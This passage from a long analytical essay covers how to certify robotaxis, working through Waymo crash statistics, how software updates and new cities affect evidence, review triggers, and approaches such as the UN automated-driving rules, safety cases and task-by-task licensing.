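| Crashes with an airbag deployment | – | 86% fewer (80–93%) | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | – | 90% fewer (78–100%) | 95% fewer |
| Status | Preprint | Accepted by a journal | Company figures |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The three results are not independent, because they all rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, and the later periods include most of the earlier miles.

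During the period Teoh and colleagues studied, companies had to report any contact with a driverless car, whereas people don't report over half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents from all companies and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

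The size of the reduction depends on that judgement. The federal files record police involvement in 16% of the incidents that the researchers judged not reportable. Counting the same share of Waymo's driverless incidents in that group would add about 49 incidents and lower the reduction from 68% to about 44%. This is a pessimistic estimate, since officers can attend a minor incident that no ordinary driver would have reported. Jang had a language model apply a written rule to similar reports, and it classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. Increasing Waymo's count in that proportion gives a reduction of about 61%.

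Waymo's adjustments increase its advantage, though there are good reasons for them. According to Awan, the fleet does about four times as much of its driving overnight, when human crash rates are highest, as people do, measured as a share of all driving. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people who drove at the same times and places as the fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Without this adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be between 69% and 75%. Waymo's data page also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes with airbag deployments, which still show an 82% reduction.

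The authors' interests differ less than the table suggests. Waymo produced two of the comparisons. IIHS paid for its own but had to use Waymo's mileage, and two of its authors had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. A fourth comparison, which the insurer Swiss Re made with Waymo, avoids the problem of reading crash descriptions by using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives its results as 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars.

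### How far the comparisons can be trusted

In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. People drove over 4,000 times as far as Waymo's cars in the IIHS study, but that difference adds little to the uncertainty, which comes almost entirely from Waymo's smaller count. The standard error of a count of 64 is about √64 = 8, or 12.5%. That alone gives an interval of roughly 60% to 75% for the reduction, and more human mileage would hardly narrow it.

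Splitting crash data by city can leave too few crashes for a precise estimate. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, and the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco than human drivers did, and a smaller share in Los Angeles. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives an overall reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities does not explain the lower crash rate.

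Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count. Jang found injuries in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars, but the driverless figure was 44% when somebody was in the car. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of that gap. Their effect on injuries per mile is smaller. If crashes of empty Waymo cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, the reduction in the IIHS study would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

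The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that a rate below it does not make a system "safe". A lower rate shows that replacing average driving with Waymo's would probably reduce injuries on the streets where the cars operate, but not that the cars match a sober, attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

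The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo had no fatal crash in the IIHS study, but human drivers in the same areas were involved in only 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. A fleet with the human rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of none. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate, 3 per 50 million miles, is almost three times the human rate.

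The longer record does not settle the question either. The percentages on Waymo's data page imply three crashes with serious injury or death in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, the reduction is at least about 85%, although the company leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. But the page does not show how many of the three crashes were fatal. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. If two of Waymo's were fatal, the chance of two or fewer at the human rate would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a conclusion about deaths.

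### What a low crash rate leaves out

These comparisons omit cases where a driverless car blocks an ambulance without touching anything, or strands a passenger by refusing to move. Waymo confirms that an unexpected stop affects its figures only if somebody then hits the stopped car. The San Francisco power cut could therefore leave Waymo's crash rate unchanged.

Defenders of crash statistics reply that injuries matter most and are the hardest outcome to manipulate. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". A company can reduce its count of stops by changing how it defines one, but an injured person, a police officer and an insurer can all contradict its account of a crash. A certifying body that weighted blocked lanes as heavily as injuries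 could also reject a system that prevents many deaths.

This is a good reason to give injuries the most weight. Other measures of severity are easier to distort. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow a car because it can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, backing crashes made up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but none remained when only tows of the other vehicle counted. Companies' crash descriptions are another weak point. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions.

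Crash statistics also omit some injuries, such as when a patient's condition worsens while an ambulance waits behind a stopped car. A certifying body can therefore keep injury crashes as the main outcome and set a separate limit on obstruction, such as minutes of delay to emergency crews per million miles. The crews' dispatchers should supply the times so that the company doesn't control both the delay and mileage figures.

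### How updates weaken earlier evidence

Most of Waymo's comparisons combine data from every software release it has used. Waymo says that dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it can hide a bad release. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to a total of around 183, and the overall reduction would fall by less than one percentage point.

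A release may also be replaced before it has produced enough evidence of its own. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or almost 4 million a week. A new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers do, which would take the fleet under four weeks. The same test for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles, or 35 weeks. Waymo took less than three months to replace the software that caused the school bus fault. A company with a twentieth of Waymo's mileage would need almost a year and a half for the serious-injury test alone.

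Discarding all earlier evidence at each update would make approval impossible, and keeping all of it would ignore the update. Bayesian methods offer something in between, since they start from what is already known and revise it as new data arrive. In a simple version, the tester multiplies the earlier events and the earlier miles by a weight w between 0 and 1, then adds the new ones. With a events in b million old miles and x events in n million new ones, the estimated rate is

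(wa + x)/(wb + n).

Suppose a fleet had 20 serious events in 100 million miles with its old software and 3 in the first 5 million miles with the new release.

| Weight of earlier evidence | Estimate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the update changed nothing relevant) | (20 + 3)/(100 + 5) = 0.22 | 0.14–0.32 |
| 0.1 | (2 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.33 | 0.11–0.68 |
| 0 (the system is effectively new) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.12–1.44 |

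If the certificate requires an estimate below 0.3, the fleet passes only when the earlier evidence gets a high weight. The certifying body must therefore choose the weight before it sees the new results, and should base it on what changed. After an update to how the car predicts the behaviour of other road users, it could keep most of the evidence on brakes and tyres but almost none on how the car behaves around buses. If the new results differ sharply from the old ones, the body should reduce the weight, because the disagreement is evidence that something changed.

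### Taking evidence to a new city

A new city raises the same problem, and it is also unclear which results from earlier cities will carry over. Across five cities, Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Suppose human drivers in a new city have 2 injury crashes per million miles. If Waymo's overall reduction of 82% carries over, its cars will have 0.36. If its average rate of 0.67 carries over instead, the reduction will be only about two-thirds.

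Data from the existing cities support the more cautious forecast. Waymo's rate varies by a factor of 1.7 between cities, while the ratio of its rate to the human rate varies by a factor of 3.5. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, where the human injury rates are lowest, the reductions are 71% and 65%. Five cities are a small sample, but a certifying body could use the variation between them to decide how much earlier evidence should count in a new city, giving it more weight when the system's rate has varied less.

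No weight can make up for conditions missing from the record. None of these cities has much snow, so even 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it. Insurers face a similar problem when they set premiums, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies their method of credibility weighting to changes in the operational design domain.

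### Reliability growth curves

Developers often argue that a system will soon be good enough because its failure rate is falling. A reliability growth curve models this decline, typically as N = ct^β, where N is the total number of failures after t miles and c is a constant. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures in its first million miles and a total of 200 by 4 million. Then β is 0.5, and the current rate is 0.5 × 200/4 = 25 per million miles. If the curve continues to 100 million miles, the rate will fall to 5 per million.

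The forecast assumes that engineers will keep finding and fixing faults at the same pace, their updates will introduce no new ones, and the driving will stay equally difficult. Engineers tend to fix common faults first because they see them most often. The remaining faults may be rarer and harder to find, and some may be more dangerous.

A fall in the crash rate may be due to chance. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate fell by a third, from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. These rates are based on 16 and 47 crashes, and if the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

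A change in reporting rules can also look like an improvement. On 16 June 2025, new federal rules set a minimum level of property damage for reports on driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of earlier incidents too minor for a person to report, so reports per mile could fall sharply after that date even if the cars drove exactly as before. Anyone who draws a growth curve should use one definition of failure throughout and start a new curve when the rules, the city or the main software changes.

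### A trigger for review

After approval, the certifying body needs a rule for deciding when new events call for a review. Suppose a fleet's approved rate and mileage imply 6 serious events per quarter, and 12 occur. If events are independent and the rate has not changed, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 12 or more is

1 − Σ e^(−6) 6^k/k! (for k from 0 to 11) ≈ 0.020.

A fleet whose rate has not changed would therefore reach 12 in about one of every fifty quarters. Reaching 12 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not mean there is a 98% chance that the fleet has become more dangerous, because that chance also depends on how often fleets get worse.

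The table shows the trade-offs among three possible thresholds for a regulator that checks ten such fleets every quarter. The last two columns show what happens when one fleet's rate doubles to 12 events per quarter.

| Review at | False alarm, per check | False alarms per year, ten fleets | Doubled rate caught in the first quarter | Average extra events before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 events | 8.4% | 3.4 | 76% | 8 |
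| 12 events | 2.0% | 0.8 | 54% | 11 |
| 14 events | 0.4% | 0.1 | 32% | 19 |

Lowering the threshold from 14 to 12 avoids about eight serious events each time a rate doubles and adds less than one false alarm a year. Lowering it again to 10 avoids another three and adds between two and three false alarms a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a review involves. If the company only has to hand over its records and explain the increase, three more reviews a year are a small burden. If each review suspends the service, passengers go back to human drivers, and some of them may be injured as a result. Frequent false alarms can also lead officials to treat reviews as a formality. A body could therefore request an explanation at 10 events and consider restrictions at 14.

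Checking each quarter separately can miss a smaller but lasting increase. Two successive quarters with 10 events each would both stay below a threshold of 12, but at the approved rate the chance of 20 or more events in half a year is only about 2%. The body can add a half-yearly check, but every additional check raises the number of false alarms, so the body should fix the whole schedule in advance.

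The expected number should come from the rate on which the approval was based, not from the human average. At the human rate on Waymo's data page, about 29 million miles would produce 6 serious injury crashes. Waymo's own record predicts only 0.3 over the same distance. If the body waited for 12, Waymo's cars could become many times more dangerous before anyone looked. When only 0.3 crashes are expected, the chance of two or more is about 4%, so even two would be unusual. With so few expected, the body should also set a trigger for less severe injuries, whose numbers would show a change sooner.

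The Poisson model fails when one cause produces many events, as in the San Francisco power cut. The body should count such a cluster once for a trigger based on frequency. It can then use a separate rule that requires a review after any single event above a certain level of harm, whatever the count.

The calculation also needs reliable mileage, which most companies do not publish. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate the total for all American driverless cars from Waymo's figure of about 170 million miles by the end of 2025 and two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. The total could be from 250 to 350 million miles. An error of that size matters for the trigger, because if the expected number of events is 7 instead of 6, the chance of 12 or more rises from 2% to 5%.

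In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, the institute's president, says that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues say their own method, in which three people read every report, is unsustainable as fleets grow. They recommend that companies report mileage by month, place and mode of operation, and that the federal files use the same injury scale as police reports. A regulator could then calculate the expected number of events as soon as each month's reports arrive.

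## Choosing what the certificate should attest

A regulator that has good tests and monthly crash data still has to decide what its certificate should state. It could state that the car passed a fixed set of tests, that the maker has a sound argument for the car's safety, that the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, or that the car has shown competence at particular tasks. Each statement needs different evidence and gives operators a very different role in the decision.

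The differences are easiest to see in a single case, here with invented figures. A robotaxi fleet drives 20 million miles in its first year in a city. Human drivers would have had 80 injury crashes over that distance, and the robotaxis have 6. They do no worse than people in any of the conditions they drive in. But they meet fire crews on emergency calls 400 times, and in 24 of these a robotaxi blocks the engine, for five minutes on average. Nobody can show that anyone died because of the delays.

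### Passing objective tests

The Vehicle Safety Act requires an American car safety standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the test procedures must also be objective and enable a manufacturer to ensure that its vehicle complies.

The manufacturer then certifies its own vehicles. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit product-testing organisation, points out in comments to NHTSA that the agency mostly acts later, through enforcement and defect investigations. An American certificate is therefore the manufacturer's declaration, which NHTSA can challenge, and not a finding by an authorised body.

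No federal standard yet covers how well software drives. Many existing standards were written for cars with human drivers, so NHTSA has had to propose a new position for the tyre information label in cars without a driver's side. On 10 March 2026 the agency said it would start writing performance requirements for driving software, which it expects to become one or more standards. Its July update describes no draft tests. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, which will gather data for these "national competency standards".

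There is a good case for certifying on tests alone. A maker knows in advance what its car has to do, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. NHTSA doesn't have to judge a long technical argument. The public also understands the idea. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars, and another 20% supported it somewhat.

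Requiring a standard to use objective terms affects which abilities it covers. The people who write it may leave out "gives way sensibly to a fire crew" because that is harder to define than stopping distance. Manufacturers can also tune their cars to a published test, and NHTSA can't prevent this with secret test cases if manufacturers must be able to check their own compliance.

Both problems have partial solutions. A standard could include a staged fire scene and require the car to clear a lane four metres wide within 30 seconds. It could also require the car to pass with a signalling dummy at every position within a published range, so that NHTSA can choose the position on the day of the test and the maker can still check the whole range beforehand. But these solutions only cover failures that somebody has already turned into a test, and each new test requires slow rulemaking.

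Operators can influence such a standard only as advisers. NHTSA's workshop in November 2025 had a round table on emergency responders, and anyone can comment on a proposed rule. Once the standard exists, a manufacturer can certify a car without consulting firefighters.

NHTSA is also updating its guidance for developers. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists emergency responders, remote assistance and road works among the possible chapters. Operators know a great deal about all three. The guidance is voluntary, though, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA may still include these subjects in its binding standards.

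### A safety case, an audited maker and monitoring in service

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules chose a different basis. On 24 June 2026 it voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving systems, its term for systems that do all of the driving while they are active. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs, and UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

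Neither vote made the rules binding. The United States voted in favour, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then begins its own process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that finds it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing.

Regulation No. 185 was still a draft on 30 July, according to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026). FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, treats the June vote as adoption, but the regulation counts as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the agreement's members object within six months. It would then enter into force on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The European Union has had separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles since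 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. His remarks appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The main duties are:

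| Duty | What the manufacturer does | What the authority can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manages safety through set processes over the system's whole life | The processes, in an audit |
| Testing | Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that the test environments are credible | The car itself, in confirmatory tests |
| Safety case | Argues from evidence that the car can do the whole driving task safely within its domain | The argument and its evidence |
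| In-service monitoring | Gives prompt notice of critical occurrences, files short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and reports trends periodically | Whether events contradict the safety case |

UN News (2026) describes the audits and the credibility requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the three kinds of testing. The reporting tiers come from Consumer Reports' account of the draft that countries discussed in early 2026.

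That draft also covers the behaviour at issue in the robotaxi case. The car must react appropriately to priority vehicles, including fire engines, and must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. Both requirements apply in normal driving, in critical situations and when something has failed. A maker therefore can't leave fire crews out of its safety case by arguing that blocking a fire engine is not a crash.

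The required level of safety is that of a "competent and careful human driver". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this concept, and no single approach is considered better than the others. This allows for different technologies, but also for disagreement about what manufacturers have to show. The Scottish Law Commission sought views on three possible standards: this one, "safer than the average human driver", and as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through fault. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

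A fragment of a safety case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical fleet claims that its cars do not hold up fire crews. It argues that a car detects an approaching engine and clears a path, and that a remote assistant advises any car that gets stuck. Its evidence is thousands of simulated encounters, staged scenes on a track, and 40 real encounters during test drives. No car blocked a crew in any of the 40 real encounters.

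An assessor can question every part of this. The simulated encounters may have assumed that an assistant was always free, and engineers may have staged the track scenes without a firefighter present. The 40 real encounters are also weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true blocking rate of about 7%, or 29 blocked crews in 400 encounters. A fleet that blocks 6% of crews has about one chance in twelve of blocking none in 40 encounters.

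The maker could therefore present an honest case that later turns out to be wrong, which is why monitoring is needed. The 24 blocked engines in the first year would contradict the claim, and the maker would have to correct the cars or the claim. A fixed test doesn't link the original evidence to later events in this way. That link is the approach's main advantage for software that changes every few weeks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account, stresses that the rules don't depend on a single performance figure. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, likewise supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

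Consumer Reports supports the approach but warns that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if only the manufacturer decides whether the car is safe enough. It wants either NHTSA to direct an evaluation or independent experts to check the manufacturer's claims. The UN rules partly address this concern because an authority reviews the case and may test the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes advice on these confirmatory tests. How much protection the tests provide will depend on whether authorities choose their own scenarios or repeat those in which the manufacturer has already shown good results.

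Monitoring has a similar weakness, because someone must decide which events to look for. A European Commission paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, reports tests of possible warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best one, the distance to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But this measure would not help to identify a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire station.

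The published outlines of the UN rules give duties to manufacturers and approval authorities but none to fire crews or remote assistants. A workshop on putting the rules into practice has co-chairs from Canada, France and Japan, and secretaries from the TÜV Association of inspection bodies and OICA, the international organisation of carmakers. Outsiders can still propose changes. When Sentient Futures, an animal advocacy group, asked the experts to count animals as road users, some wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, but they agreed to explore the idea. A firefighters' association could also try submitting a proposal.

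Two proposals for the next phase would bring the rules closer to operators' concerns. The European Commission suggests an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A British paper distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving and suggests possible requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote help does not arrive. Both proposals are relevant to failures like the one during the San Francisco power cut.

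### Measured results on the road

Families for Safe Streets, a US group that supports crash victims and campaigns to end traffic crashes, wants approval of driverless vehicles to depend on results. Its policy counsel, Marco Conner, sets out the "Gain & Guard Rule" in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. Under this rule, driverless vehicles must be at least ten times as safe as human drivers on average across all their operational design domains, and no less safe in any single domain. In the long term, the group wants them to be a hundred times safer.

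Conner says commercial aviation is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile. In his view, thousands of avoidable deaths would still occur if cars were only slightly better than the average driver. The public can also easily understand the rule, and a maker can't meet it with a persuasive document or by training its cars on a test track.

However, "on average" needs a definition. Suppose people have 4 injury crashes per million miles both by day and on wet nights, while a robotaxi has 0.2 by day and 2 on wet nights. The robotaxi is 20 times safer by day but only twice as safe on wet nights.

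| How the regulator takes the average | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the two ratios, 20 and 2 | 11 times safer |
| All crashes over all miles, half of them on wet nights | 3.6 times safer |
| All crashes over all miles, a tenth of them on wet nights | 10.5 times safer |

The same car passes or fails depending on the formula and on where the company sends it. The part of the rule that forbids worse results than human drivers in any domain doesn't prevent this, because the robotaxi is better than people on wet nights too. The regulator has to fix the formula and the mix of conditions before it sees the results. It also has to define each domain itself, or a company could hide poor results in heavy rain by defining a domain that includes all weather.

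The choice of outcome also matters. Ten times safer means a 90% reduction. Waymo reports reductions of 82% in crashes with any injury and 95% in those with serious injury or death, so only the second meets that threshold.

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure results before the cars drive. Families for Safe Streets therefore proposes that a system start in simulation, move to controlled operation on real roads, and enter full service only after it meets the rule. The controlled stage has to be large enough to show whether the system meets it. If human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet needs to drive 7.5 million miles without one to show at 95% confidence that it is ten times safer. Even a fleet that is 20 times safer has only a 22% chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

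Evidence for rare conditions takes even longer to collect. To show that it is no worse than people in one domain, a fleet has to drive 750,000 miles there without an injury crash. If snowy nights account for 1% of its driving, it has to cover 75 million miles in total. A regulator could group similar conditions or accept simulation for the rare ones, but the certificate would then no longer be based only on measured results.

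American law already has a related test for exemptions. NHTSA may exempt a vehicle from a safety standard on several grounds. One is that the standard would block the vehicle's sale even though it is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. Consumer Reports wants the agency to limit exemptions and warns that broad findings of "overall safety" could replace standards that NHTSA can enforce.

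Operators have no say in a certificate based on crash rates, since a collision counts the same whatever a firefighter thinks of the car. But Families for Safe Streets adds a separate scheme for traffic violations. Regulators would intervene more forcefully as violations accumulate and could eventually suspend the service, even if nobody had been measurably harmed. Conner's examples of violations are passing stopped school buses and blocking crosswalks. Police officers and others who record violations would therefore influence the outcome, although the proposal gives them no seat on the certifying body.

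### Competence shown task by task

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook offers task-based certification for autonomous systems, and the Institute for Defense Analyses had earlier set out a licensing framework. The certificate lists what the system may do. The certifying body extends the list as the system shows it can do more, much as people learning a dangerous trade usually gain permissions one at a time.

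For a robotaxi, the list might begin with dry streets by day and continue with wet nights, school buses, junctions under police control and emergency scenes. For each task, the car would pass tests and then work under supervision before an experienced practitioner signed off the result. A fire captain could help define competent behaviour at a fire, watch the car in staged scenes, and refuse to sign if it gets in the way. This approach gives operators more direct power over approval than any of the others.

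NHTSA already does something similar with exemptions. It used to attach one fixed set of conditions, if any, for the whole life of the exempted vehicles. It now issues a first operational authorisation suited to what the system can do at the time, and can widen or change it later. The agency describes a service that starts at low speed in a small area and grows as the technology improves. It has granted Zoox, a robotaxi company, an exemption with oversight of this kind for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. This shows that a regulator can work with permissions that change, although it is not a full licensing scheme because NHTSA decides from an application and not from a practitioner's examination.

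A list of tasks suits people because they bring general ability to each one. A learner driver who can stop for a school bus and give way to a fire engine will probably cope when both appear at once, but a machine may not. Twenty tasks can combine in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is too many to examine separately. The certifying body can reduce the risk with a final exercise that combines tasks at random and a period of supervised service in which unplanned combinations occur, although neither covers every case.

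Software updates are also a difficulty, because a new release may change how a car behaves in every task, whereas a person rarely loses one skill while learning another. After a major release, the certifying body would have to repeat at least a short version of every examination. Involving practitioners each time would be too expensive, so they could approve a recorded set of test cases once and return only when the results change.

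### What each approach would decide about the robotaxi

The hypothetical fleet would get a different decision under each approach, both before it opens and after its first year.

| Basis of the certificate | Before the service opens | After the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Objective tests | Approval, unless the standard includes a fire scene that the car fails | The certificate stands; the regulator can investigate a defect |
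| Safety case and monitoring | Approval, if the assessor accepts the 40 encounters | The maker must correct the cars or the claim about fire crews |
| Measured results | Permission for a pilot only | Probably approval on crashes; possible suspension for violations |
| Competence by task | Permission for ordinary driving, with restrictions near emergencies | The restrictions stay until fire officers are satisfied |

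A regulator that relies on tests would have to deal with the blocked fire engines separately. NHTSA has shown that it can do this kind of work. From June 2025 to July 2026, its contacts with companies after crash reports helped open seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. But none of the 24 blocked engines involved a crash, so crash reports would not reveal them. The agency would have to learn of them from fire crews, as it did with the incidents behind its July 2026 letter.

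Under the Gain & Guard Rule, 6 crashes instead of 80 makes the fleet 13 times safer, which exceeds the tenfold gain. With so few crashes, though, chance could have helped. The expected number might be almost 12, which would make the fleet only about seven times safer, so a regulator that wants 95% confidence in the tenfold gain would have to extend the pilot. The blocked engines count only under the violations scheme, where the decision depends on the chosen threshold.

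Task-based certification identifies the weakness most directly, but restricting the service to work around it is hard. A robotaxi can avoid motorways but not fires, which can start on any street where it drives. The certifying body could keep the cars away from fire stations, require the company to accept live road closures from dispatchers, or demand staff who can reach a stuck car within minutes. If none of these works, it makes little sense to permit ordinary driving, which includes meeting fire engines.

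Withdrawing the whole service would also do harm, because human drivers would have about 74 more injury crashes a year over the same 20 million miles. That harm has to be weighed against 24 delays that add up to two hours, any one of which could be fatal. These figures support a strict limit on delays, with restrictions until the fleet meets it, rather than a ban. A ban would become reasonable if the delays grew longer or the company failed to reduce them.

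The safety case suits this decision best because it can include the other kinds of evidence. The maker would claim that its cars don't delay crews beyond a stated limit. A staged fire scene would test that claim objectively, dispatch records would measure the actual delays, and the certificate would restrict the service until both were satisfactory. China seems to be moving towards a similar combination. Its representative told the UN's working group that its regulation builds on the draft global one and adds more detailed provisions.

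The fire service should have a formal role in such a scheme. It could set the limit on delay, approve the staged scene and supply the times. It should not have an unrestricted veto, because it suffers from every delay but gains little from the crashes the fleet prevents.

### Gaming the certificate

Makers will aim at whatever earns the certificate. The best-known example is tuning a system to published tests, but a safety case gives makers more room to do this. The guidance to the UN rules allows different definitions of a careful driver, so a maker could calculate its results under several and present the most favorable. An assessor can prevent this by requiring the maker to choose its definition before the final tests and by asking which others it tried.

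Under task-based certification, a company can gain by defining tasks narrowly. "Gives way to a fire engine that approaches from behind with its siren on" is much easier to meet than "does not delay fire crews", and a list of narrow tasks can look impressive. Operators are well placed to object because they know which situations a definition leaves out.

Measured injuries are harder to manipulate, but the regulator still depends on the company for data on mileage and driving conditions. It can use dispatch records, rather than company data, to identify blocked fire engines.

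### Cost to small developers

A public test is usually the cheapest way for a small company to get certified, because it can hire a track for a few weeks and knows when it has finished. The cost rises if each new failure leads to another test.

A safety case and an audited management system cost about the same regardless of fleet size. In an invented example where they cost $5 million, a company with 50 cars pays $100,000 per car and one with 2,500 cars pays $2,000. International rules can spread the cost further. NHTSA expects the global regulation to let manufacturers expand into other countries without redoing their basic safety and validation work for each one.

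A certificate based on measured results favours large companies most. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year needs 18 months to cover 7.5 million miles, and a single injury crash in that time would make the wait longer. A fleet of 2,500 such cars needs about three weeks. The regulator can allow a small developer to offer fewer miles and stronger test evidence, but it should not lower the required level of safety, because a pedestrian faces the same danger whatever the size of the company.

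Task-based certification lets a small company start with a modest service and earn money before it can do everything, though the company may pay for more examinations in total. Shared examination sites and standard tasks would help, as the NIST tests helped makers of rescue robots.

### Whether the regulator can judge the evidence

Running a defined test takes less expertise than finding a gap in a 500-page argument written by the maker's best engineers. The UN rules therefore set competence requirements for the authorities too. In reply to a question from Switzerland, the United Kingdom said these requirements apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to one that receives another country's approval.

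This makes sense, since few countries can employ a full team of specialists. But where countries recognise one another's approvals, a weak decision in one can affect roads in many others. Manufacturers may also prefer to apply where the review is least demanding. Publishing how often each authority refuses a case or asks for changes would show these differences.

Learned systems are harder to assess. Japan has asked the UN experts to consider driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to the choice of action. In its paper, Japan warns that it is hard to see how such models reach a decision, that their behaviour can be difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. An assessor can't check separately whether such a system detected the fire engine and whether it planned correctly, so the assessor has to rely more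 on evidence about how the whole car behaves.

An audit of the company's processes can establish that engineers record hazards, review changes and investigate incidents, but not that they recognised the right hazards. In the robotaxi case, the auditor might find a perfect record of how the company handled collisions and no entry for delayed fire crews. An authority with few specialists may still be tempted to audit the processes and pay less attention to the car.

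The same distinction matters for the AI models behind many software agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks. It does not require outside audits. An auditor who checked only whether a company followed its framework would not learn whether the framework was sufficient.

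### Who gets to see the evidence

A regulator can publish a test result in one line, but a safety case contains design details that competitors would like to read, so makers will want to keep much of it confidential. If they do, a fire chief could not know that a company had claimed its cars do not block fire engines, and would have no reason to send in the dispatch records that disprove the claim.

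The certifying body can avoid this by publishing the claims and a short description of the evidence for each, and keeping the software and detailed data confidential. Local services could then challenge a claim without seeing the design. They would also need to know the conditions of approval, such as how quickly the company has promised to move a stuck car.

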